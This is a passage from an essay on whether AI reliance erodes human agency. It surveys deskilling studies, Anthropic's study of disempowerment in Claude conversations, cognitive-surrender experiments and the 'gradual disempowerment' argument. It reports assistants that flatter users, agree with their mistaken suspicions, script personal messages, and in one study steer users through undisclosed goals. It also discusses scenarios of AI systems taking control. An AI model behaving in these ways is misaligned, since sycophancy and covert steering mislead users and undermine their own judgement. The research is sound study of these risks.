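Delegation can also free people for work in which they have more influence. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that considered teachers who let AI write feedback on students' work. The teachers could use the time they saved to help students act on the feedback. They might become worse at writing comments but have more influence on what their students learn. Anyone who argues that losing skills means losing agency has to count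 such gains as well.

### Doctors with the software switched off

Some of the best evidence on the first two premises comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. If using the software weakens doctors' own ability to find adenomas, they should find fewer with it off than they did before they started using it.

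In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* that 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland found adenomas less often when working without AI after their centres had introduced it. The study, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to use AI, and each period was short, so a different mix of patients or a seasonal change could explain some of the fall.

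A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The main measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% when they worked without it again. Once the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy, the first and last phases were almost the same. Among the six experienced doctors, the share went from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%, and neither change was statistically significant.

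Results varied between doctors. Three of the less experienced doctors got worse between the first and last phases, two got better and two stayed about the same, while the experienced doctors split evenly. Some doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, and the average examination in the last phase came nearly a year and a half after the average one in the first, so ordinary improvement could have masked some loss of skill from AI.

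The two studies are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after the software is gone. They also cite research by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software was on. A doctor who is used to waiting for a marker may look less widely for a while without forgetting what an adenoma looks like.

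The results are consistent with a small lasting loss of skill, but probably not with a large one. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma after AI was introduced were 0.69 times the odds before. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the corresponding ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The comparison is rough because the studies counted different growths and the Norwegian ratio does not adjust for differences between patients. These Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software on, so they may never have relied on it much.

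A doctor wants to find and remove adenomas, so if she gets worse at detecting them without AI, she is less able to do what she wants to do. This is a loss of agency in one respect, though only when the software is off. Neither study tested whether doctors who use AI become worse at catching its mistakes, which would matter more for supervision. The studies also didn't suggest that doctors had lost the power to decide what to do about a polyp once they had found it.

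### Learning with an AI assistant

AI might weaken skills that experienced doctors already have, but students and trainees may never acquire them, and experiments on learning have found larger effects. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this in mathematics lessons in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), and published their results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the randomised trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school, over four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023.

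KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* compares students who practised with ordinary ChatGPT, with a tutor version that gave hints but withheld the answers, and without AI. Students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on the test afterwards. Those with the tutor version solved 127% more practice problems correctly than the group without AI, and did about as well on the test. The hints therefore prevented the harm, but solving more problems in practice did not improve what students could do by themselves. This fits Yao's point that good output is poor evidence of ability once a machine can help to produce it.

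Knowledge at Wharton adds that students who used AI were too optimistic about their learning. This overconfidence is a more direct problem for agency than the lower scores. A student who knows she is bad at algebra can get help or choose a course that does not need it. If she wrongly thinks she has learned it, she bases those choices on a false belief about her ability.

Adults at work may be different, since they already know how to learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a code library none of them had used. Most had been coding for at least seven years. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

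The AI assistant did not make people significantly faster on average, but everyone who had it finished, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. (Shen and Tamkin call it 17%, and Anthropic's summary gives average scores of 50% and 67%.) The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more about errors because they ran into more of them and had to fix them alone.

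People used the assistant in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted users into six groups.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
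| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The people who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well as those who had no assistant, and they were quicker than most other users. The two highest scorers had the assistant write the code first and then asked about it, so having it write the code did not always go with poor learning. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked more questions may have been more interested in Trio.

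Of these trials, this one bears most directly on the third premise, because people who supervise an AI system's code need to find its errors. But the quiz came straight after the task, so it does not show whether those who handed over the coding would have caught up within a week. It also does not show whether they would have noticed a serious fault in a program they cared about. They had learned less about one library, Trio, but they could still decide what to build and whether to use that library.

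The pilot studies also support the second premise. In the first, 35% of the people Shen and Tamkin told to work without AI used it anyway. In the next group, about 25% still did, despite a stricter warning. People may avoid practice when they easily can, even if they are paid to practise.

The assistant in this experiment was a chat program based on GPT-4o, an older model. Shen and Tamkin expected greater losses with coding agents, which do longer pieces of work and do not require people to spend time composing questions. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) has since reported that coding agents increase productivity but harm understanding. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) offers evidence that design can help, reporting that people hand over less of their thinking to AI assistants when they receive feedback on it.

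Experiments that last an hour or a few lessons cannot show what happens over a career. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. One pattern of practice was associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those who had been on teams for two elite competitions. The study's explanation is that contests without AI select people who use it to support their practice rather than to avoid practising. The study was observational, so other differences between elite competitors and everyone else could also explain the result.

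*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that in controlled experiments, AI help often improves people's immediate performance but leaves their later ability to work without it the same or worse, depending on the design. It does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. The experiments that can measure learning involve few people, and the much larger records of AI use do not show what users have learned.

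The trials therefore reasonably support the first two premises, especially for people who are still learning and who hand over the whole task. They support the third much less, because they measured skill and not agency. A better test would check whether people who had lost the skill still noticed a flawed result, or whether they could pursue a different aim when asked. None of these trials measured moral judgement, so Vallor's worry remains largely untested.

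The town's council does not need to wait for those results, because practice would take fairly little of its planners' time. If each of the five planners drew two plans a year the old way, at 80 hours a plan, they would use 800 of the office's 8,000 hours. They would then have about 3.6 hours to check each of the other 1,990 plans, down from four. The council would still have to find out whether two plans a year were enough to maintain the planners' judgement, perhaps by including a few bad drawings among the plans they check.

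## Whether people who rely on AI advice still judge for themselves

Suppose a councillor in the town can read a plan as well as she ever could, but before each vote she asks an AI assistant whether new homes matter more than the flood meadow, and she votes as it recommends. Her vote still counts, but it is doubtful whether she is acting on her own reasons. Supporters of the decline view can use this case to argue their position without relying on skill loss. The case is also a problem for the division view, because directing work largely means judging which aims to choose and which results are good.

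### Beliefs, values and actions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. This definition takes people's circumstances as given. A prisoner has fewer options than a millionaire, but either can understand their position or be deceived about it.

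The paper's main example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the land is degraded scrub when in fact endangered species live there. Or she might know what the forest contains but, under pressure she doesn't notice, adopt the view that economic needs should come first. Or she might be clear about both the facts and her values, but be short of time and ask the assistant to write her public comment, which then misstates her position.

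Losing a skill is disempowering in this sense only if people need the skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on them. Sharma and colleagues also use the example of sailors who switch from navigating by the stars to using GPS. The person whose comment misstated her position, however, was disempowered without losing any ability, since she could still write a better comment. Deference isn't necessarily a problem either. Children defer to their parents, and some adults choose relationships in which somebody else decides.

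Sharma and colleagues also distinguish disempowerment from diminished agency, because a person can act very effectively on values that someone manipulated her into holding. They use "agency" to mean something like effectiveness. The philosopher Carina Prunkl, whom they cite, similarly separates authenticity, or pursuing goals that are truly one's own, from the capacity to pursue goals and influence the world. But if agency means acting on one's own reasons, it requires authenticity, and the effective but manipulated person lacks some agency.

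False beliefs affect agency differently from priorities absorbed from someone else. Like Davidson's man with the coffee, someone who supports clearing a forest she believes is scrub still acts, and for her own reasons, but she does not intentionally destroy a forest. Her mistake prevents her from shaping events as she intends. Someone who has absorbed another's priorities may have exactly the effect she intends, but for reasons that are not fully her own.

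It is hard to say what makes a value one's own. Everyone gets values partly from parents, teachers and friends, so a value can be one's own even if it came from outside. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, but this leaves open how to tell discovery from persuasion. One possible test, in the spirit of Frankfurt's idea that persons care which desires move them, is whether someone would keep a value if she knew how she acquired it. Suppose the councillor learns that her assistant favours roads because of a quirk in its training. Her new enthusiasm for roads was probably never hers if it disappears at that point, but she has a fair claim to it if she still finds the argument convincing.

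### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues applied their framework to 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading individual conversations.

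Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so the ratings mostly measure the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes how patients understand their own health. This creates a potential for disempowerment even if she always serves their interests. Similarly, a "severe" rating for actions means that a user handed over many decisions in different areas of life, not that the decisions were bad. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

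| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements that are not the user's own | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions out of line with the user's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. People therefore seem to hand over their judgement most on questions whose answers depend on what they care about.

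Signs of harm were rarer. Sharma and colleagues looked for users who acted on false beliefs or expressed regret. They found signs that false beliefs had taken hold in 0.048% of conversations (about one in 2,100) and signs of actions that did not fit the user's values in 0.018% (about one in 5,600). They found no such signs for value judgements. They think these figures are probably minimums, since people who regret sending a message may not tell the assistant. The figures may also include some false positives, because people can regret a message that expressed their views perfectly but was badly received. But some users described something close to an inauthentic act, writing that "it wasn't me" after they had sent Claude's drafts to partners or relatives.

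Most of these users had asked Claude for the help it gave, with requests such as "write this for me" and "what should I do?", and Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency. In one group of conversations, Claude scripted romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges, specifying the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. Where the risk was false beliefs, Claude more often agreed with a user's suspicions than made up claims of its own. Users in those cases still made their own judgements, but Claude didn't offer the disagreement that might have corrected them.

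Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before, but the releases alone cannot explain the rise because it took several months. A shift towards riskier topics does not fully explain it either, because rates also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Or they may have sent fewer complaints about basic mistakes as the models made fewer of them, which would have left a larger share of personal conversations in the sample.

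Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favorably than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. A company that trained its assistant to win approval could therefore end up encouraging dependence. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 360 artificial prompts with a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not make disempowering replies much more or less common.

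Two of the study's four authors work at Anthropic, which was studying its own product and using its own models to rate the conversations. This is an obvious weakness, and outsiders cannot read the conversations to check the ratings. But the results are not flattering to the company, and the researchers published their prompts so that others could repeat the analysis on other assistants. They also compared the model's ratings with human ones, and over 95% were within one level of each other. That is a generous standard on a four-level scale, since it counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement.

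The transcripts have a more basic limitation: they do not show what people would have done without Claude. Someone who asks Claude whether to leave her partner might otherwise have asked a friend who has always disliked him. Nobody can say that Claude reduced her agency without knowing whether she would have judged better with the friend, or alone.

### What daily users report

Between April and June 2025, Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, chosen mainly because they used chatbots every day (*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, 2026). Participants recorded examples of their use in a video diary and gave interviews of about two hours at home or at work. The researchers interviewed 12 of them again later. Google sponsored the study and employs several of its authors.

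People most often reported a stronger sense of agency. Beacock and colleagues sorted the gains into five dimensions. Instrumental gains helped people finish tasks, as when a man identified a door part by photographing it. Cognitive gains helped them think clearly, affective gains helped them understand and manage their feelings, and relational gains helped them deal with other people. Structural gains helped them navigate or influence institutions and complex systems. For example, the father of an autistic son said he could now test whether clinicians knew their subject.

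Some of the gains people described were large. A woman in Singapore credited AI with higher pay and more respect from her male colleagues. Rhonda (all names are pseudonyms), an American business owner, said it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult. Ten hours before a meeting, it also failed to produce an investor presentation it had promised her, but she kept using it. Beacock and colleagues conclude that people put up with errors because they care more about what they feel able to do.

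Structural gains were the least common, and people generally did not feel that AI helped them shape the labour market, government or the technology itself. A Berlin actor said of AI's effect on society, "I can't stop it." Many also worried about AI's effect on themselves. One man was pleased with his improved data analysis, but feared he was "getting dumb" when he caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum. Others feared addiction or dependence but did not plan to change how they used AI.

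People with unpredictable lives and little support reported the largest gains. Angela, who had lost a parent and drifted away from her friends, relied on a chatbot as her trainer, adviser and "big sister". She credited it with helping her reverse her prediabetes, leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Sharma and colleagues found the potential for disempowerment more often among vulnerable users, and most often in conversations about relationships. Their software might have rated the potential for disempowerment in Angela's conversations as severe, even though she thought they had transformed her life.

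Neither the transcripts nor the interviews can show who is right about someone like Angela, because the transcripts would leave out her view of what happened next and the interviews depend on it. Beacock and colleagues accept that some perceived gains may be illusory. They also recruited daily users, so they probably missed people who had stopped using AI because it made them feel less in control.

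### Cognitive surrender

In an experiment, researchers can control the advice and know the right answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10 cents.

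Shaw and Nave wanted to test for "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny and letting it replace both intuition and deliberation. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over a limited task, such as doing a sum on a calculator, but keeps control of the reasoning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students' work on maths problems, uses the same contrast to explain why generative AI reduced what students retained, whereas calculators had not.

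In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot. On each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. In a later experiment with 450 people, about half were paid for correct answers and given immediate feedback. The table shows the share of puzzles people solved, including those for which they ignored the chatbot.

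| | Without AI | AI gave the right answer | AI gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Later experiment, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Later experiment, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The follow rate of 79.8% exaggerates how much people surrendered their judgement. The chatbot gave wrong answers that already tempt people, so some of those who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence, because it means that wrong advice led some people into mistakes they would have avoided alone. Some people may also have checked the chatbot's explanation and found it plausible, in which case they did judge for themselves, but wrongly.

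Following the advice was not foolish either. If the AI gives the right answer with probability *p*, the expected score in the first experiment is 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*). This exceeds 45.8, the score without AI, whenever *p* is above about 0.36. Even a chatbot that was wrong 60% of the time would therefore have raised people's scores, assuming they followed it as readily as they did here. For those with money and feedback, the threshold is about 0.53, because they scored higher without AI. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational".

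Money and feedback also raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected, from 20.0% to 42.3%. People evidently could still judge for themselves, so surrender looks partly like a decision about effort, which is less alarming than a loss of ability. But feedback requires somebody to know the right answer, and nobody can tell the councillor just after she votes that she was wrong to prefer homes to the meadow.

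AI also made people more confident. In the first experiment, those with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, against 65.3% for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, even when the advice is wrong and people earn money for accuracy. A councillor with an AI assistant may therefore be less likely to notice when she should delay a vote to find out more.

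It is unclear how far these results depend on the chatbot's manner. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Shaw and Nave did not test whether humanlike cues cause surrender. Their chatbot, like Shen and Tamkin's, ran on GPT-4o. Shaw and Nave's puzzles also had little to do with anyone's values.

### Feeling in control and being in control

Psychologists use "sense of agency" for the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, explored how this feeling develops in conversation. For a month, 22 adults chatted with Day, an AI companion that had conversational goals they did not know about at first. They had about 192 sessions, totaling some 75 hours. The researchers then interviewed them and revealed Day's strategies and the profiles it had built of them.

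After the disclosure, some participants felt empowered, while others felt that Day had been manipulating them. The disclosure could not change who had steered the earlier conversations, so at least some participants must have misjudged their control either before it or after. People may also underestimate their control. Day's persistent questions sometimes made participants feel "pushed", although they could leave the chat whenever they liked. Yun and colleagues relied on interviews and did not score how much control participants felt, so their study cannot show how large such mistakes usually are.

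People can be wrong about whether they are in control. They tend to feel in control when events go as they expected and they can explain what they did. But whether they are in control depends partly on what would have happened if they had wanted something else, which they never experience. Suppose a councillor's AI assistant always recommends building homes, and she wants them built too. Every vote will feel like her own choice. She would learn how much the assistant influenced her only if her preferences changed and she noticed that her votes did not.

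An assistant that agrees with its users can widen the gap between feeling agency and having it. Sheilagh, an early-career musician, told Beacock and colleagues that her chatbot reminded her of "all the good things" in herself, which made her dreams seem worth pursuing. The feeling has helped produce real agency if she writes more songs as a result. But if the chatbot would have given the same praise whatever she had written, she learns nothing about her songs from it and may spend years on a plan that an honest critic would have improved.

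People can also have more control than they feel. One of Beacock's participants, Lila, got stuck revising emails because she assumed that ChatGPT's drafts were better than anything she could write. She was free to send her own version, but her low opinion of it made that hard to do. Other people have control but don't exercise it. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object. They could have intervened, as Frankfurt's coasting driver could, but they were not ready to.

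The column argues that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than a clear lack of it. This is plausible for a council, because residents might demand a say if they knew that software was choosing their roads, but may not think to ask if they believe the councillors are choosing.

### When advice enlarges judgement

People have always depended on advice, and few would say that a patient who asks three doctors about an operation judges less for herself than one who asks nobody. She learns her options and their risks from the doctors, and may realise that she cares more about walking again than about avoiding pain. Advice like this improves her beliefs and clarifies her values, so by Sharma and colleagues' standards it empowers her. Deciding whom to trust is also a judgement, and often the only one that people who cannot assess the medicine can make.

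AI could offer the same benefits to people who can't consult three doctors. The father who learned to question his son's clinicians used one adviser to get more out of others. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, correct answers from the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points. An assistant can also ask questions and withhold its verdict. It gets the best rating on Sharma and colleagues' scale if it helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgement.

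AI advice differs from a doctor's in ways that weaken this case. One assistant may advise millions of people, so a slight bias could shift all their judgements the same way. An assistant that selects which options the councillor hears about also has some agenda control, even if she weighs those options herself. The benefits of personal advice are also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, one by Kirk and colleagues and one by Luettgau and colleagues. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. They also cite Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattering AI made people less willing to repair a quarrel.

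Whether people follow good advice more readily than bad is a better sign of independent judgment than how often they use an assistant, since a careful person may consult one more often than a careless person. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants followed good advice only slightly more readily than bad. The difference was much larger when participants had money and feedback. For questions of value, researchers would need to record people's priorities before they get advice, then check whether their decisions follow those priorities or the assistant's leaning. They would also need to ask again weeks later, because people may come to regret a decision or endorse it more firmly.

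The town could run a small version of this test. Suppose it has 20 councillors, and each writes down whether she would give up part of the meadow for homes. Half of each camp then consult an assistant that argues for the homes, and the other half consult one that argues for keeping the meadow. If nearly everyone votes as her assistant recommended, the advice determined the votes, though this may be because the arguments were good. To check, each councillor would then hear the opposing assistant's case. A councillor who judged for herself should be able to answer it or give a reason for changing her mind, while one who surrendered her judgment will probably accept the second recommendation as readily as the first. With only 20 people the test could detect only a large effect, so the council would learn more by also inviting a few hundred residents to take part.

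## Whether people keep influence when their work is no longer needed

The town's residents could keep all their skills, judge each plan for themselves, and still find that nobody has to listen to them. A bus company listens to its drivers partly because a strike would stop the buses. If the buses drive themselves, the company can ignore its former drivers, even if they know the routes as well as ever. They have lost leverage, the influence people have because others need their work, taxes, consent or cooperation.

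The second argument for the decline view is that nearly everyone could lose leverage in this way. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, contrast this slow loss with scenarios in which AI systems suddenly seize control. Nobody has to plan it, and no machine has to disobey. Companies, governments and individuals only have to keep choosing whatever works better or costs less. The argument has five main premises:

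1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they cannot work without people.
2. AI will offer cheaper or better substitutes for people in almost all of their roles.
3. Competition rewards those who use the substitutes and punishes those who don't.
4. Once people have lost their leverage, votes and consumer choice cannot protect their interests alone.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in the others, until people can no longer recover their influence.

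Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people end up unable to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps permanently. They think this could even lead to human extinction, if people could no longer get what they need to survive.

The first premise is modest. Kulveit and colleagues accept that governments have seized property and committed genocide, and that markets still support human trafficking. But even the cruellest governments of the past needed people to work and fight for them, which limited how badly they could treat everyone at once.

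### The economy

Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply a customer with coffee because she can pay for it, and she can pay mainly because somebody needs her work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and that pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of the economy for over a century. People therefore steer the economy as buyers and as workers, mostly without trying to. They can also steer it deliberately, by striking, boycotting a company or refusing to work in an industry they think harmful. A weapons firm that few engineers want to join has to pay more or change what it makes, unless it can use AI engineers.

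Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones. A calculator did the sums, but somebody still had to know which sums to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over the complex tasks too, so displaced workers might find no better job to move to. They also think several pressures would speed up the change. Firms that insist on human approval would be slower than their rivals. Training an expert takes years, while a company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing. Employers must follow wage and safety rules for people, but few similar rules apply to AI. And if firms and students expect machines to take over a job, they stop investing in the skills for it, which makes the takeover more likely.

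Workers might get little warning from their wages that they are losing leverage, and even a decade of good pay would not prove that their leverage was safe. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues based on earlier economic simulations, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task. Wages probably rise because the tasks that still need people limit how much can be produced, which makes the people who can do them more valuable.

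Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose the town's residents account for £70 million of the £100 million that people and businesses spend there each year. Twenty years later, total spending has reached £1 billion and the residents spend £140 million. If prices have stayed the same, the residents can buy twice as much as before, but they are relatively disempowered because their share of spending has fallen from 70% to 14%. Now suppose AI businesses have also bid up the price of land and energy, and prices in general have tripled. The residents' £140 million then buys a third less than their £70 million used to. If this continues until they struggle to afford food and heating, they are absolutely disempowered, even though the town as a whole looks richer.

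A smaller share does not necessarily mean less agency, just as the planners did not lose agency merely because the office drew more plans. Residents who can buy twice as much can do more of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues would still count the smaller share as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct most of its resources towards ends it had chosen. Their view seems right for things that people get only by outbidding others, such as a field beside the river. It is less convincing for coffee, since residents are no worse off if a data centre spends large sums on something else.

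People might also keep their income without working, as retired investors do. Kulveit and colleagues accept that shares, redistribution or a basic income could keep people well off in the relative case. But they doubt that ownership would preserve people's power. They cite Millidge's argument that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many people also own almost nothing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the harsher case, in which AI displaces people from viable jobs until they cannot afford to meet basic needs. Much of the remedy it proposes comes after people are displaced, and involves managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people's needs are met. Governments would probably have to do most of this, so people's economic security would depend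 on their influence over the state.

### How far employers have replaced people

The second and third premises are mostly forecasts, and the evidence on jobs only partly supports them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that overall employment in the United States kept growing, while employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% in relative terms. Their August 2026 update again found no widespread displacement, but put employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. The gap could have other causes, such as a slump in hiring at technology companies. But we would also expect it if firms were keeping their experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners, and it would fit the worry that new planners never learn to draw a street.

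Employment is also an imperfect measure of leverage. A translator may keep her job for years after her employer could have replaced her, but she will find it harder to get a raise by threatening to leave. It would help to know whether strikes still win concessions in the occupations where AI is most capable. Kulveit and colleagues propose other measures, including the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of national income, counted separately from labour and capital.

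Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to replace people slowly. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Adoption can take decades because organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant. They expect people to remain in control, with more and more jobs consisting of instructing and supervising AI systems.

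Slow adoption would give people time to respond, but it would not refute an argument about gradual change. The prediction about supervision is a more serious challenge to that argument. If companies cannot run AI systems without human supervisors, the supervisors have leverage, as the bus drivers did. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI systems will probably work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee closely, and that firms which insist on strict oversight will lose business to those which don't.

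This depends on how much mistakes cost a company. It may save money by letting AI write its advertising slogans unchecked and lose nothing when one fails, but if it lets AI design bridges unchecked, it may find that nobody will insure it. Where customers, insurers or courts penalise careless firms, competition can favour human oversight, as long as people catch errors that machines miss. The third premise is therefore more plausible for some industries than for others.

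### The state

States have needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in arguing that this need helped make governments more responsive. States had a reason to build schools if they wanted skilled workers, and to extend political rights if they wanted a willing army. They add that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education and the rule of law, which helped bring about democracy two generations later. Even dictators depend on police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

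AI could weaken this dependence. Suppose the town council has a yearly budget of £10 million, of which residents pay £8 million. A company then opens a data centre nearby and pays the council another £30 million a year in tax. The table shows how much of its income the council would lose if each party stopped paying.

| | Before the data centre | After it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Council's yearly income | £10 million | £40 million |
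| Loss if residents stop paying | 80% | 20% |
| Loss if the company leaves | None | 75% |

The residents still pay as much as before, and the rules for council elections are the same. The council can also afford better parks and schools. But it could now survive a tax strike by the residents, whereas it would struggle if a quarrel with the company lost it three-quarters of its budget. If the company wants a road across the flood meadow and the residents don't, councillors have to weigh the risk of losing votes against the risk of losing that money.

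Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about soldiers, police and officials. If machines do this work, there are fewer people who could refuse an order. AI could also help a government predict protests and stop them before they grow, which would make a revolt, the traditional last resort, much harder. Politicians might rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing ones. Citizens would still vote, but their votes might have little effect on what the government did.

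Residents can vote out councillors who ignore them, however much the company pays in tax. But an election removes a government only if officials, police and soldiers accept the result. A defeated ruler who tries to stay in office needs many of them to help him, and they can stop him if enough refuse. He would need far less help if he controlled machines that could do their work. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible where machines have taken over law enforcement. It is much weaker where AI systems provide most of the tax revenue but people still enforce the law.

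### Pensioners, children and oil

States already look after many people with little economic leverage. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, who have stopped working, and on young children, who have not started. This spending would refute the first premise if the premise meant that states serve only the people they need. But pensioners vote, and most taxpayers expect to grow old. Children will work one day, and their parents vote. People with severe disabilities who will never work are a harder case for Kulveit and colleagues. States support them largely because other people care what happens to them.

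Concern for others can protect people who have no leverage, at least when those who care have some influence themselves. It is less clear what would happen if nobody had leverage. Pensioners today can count on the support of workers whom the state needs. If the state needed no one's work, everyone would be in the same position as pensioners, and state payments would depend on votes, law and the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines.

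Oil-rich countries come closer to testing whether people keep influence when their work is no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues compare states funded by AI profits to "rentier states", which depend more on income such as oil revenue than on taxing their citizens. A ruler with oil money needs less tax revenue, so he has less reason to bargain with taxpayers. He can also buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

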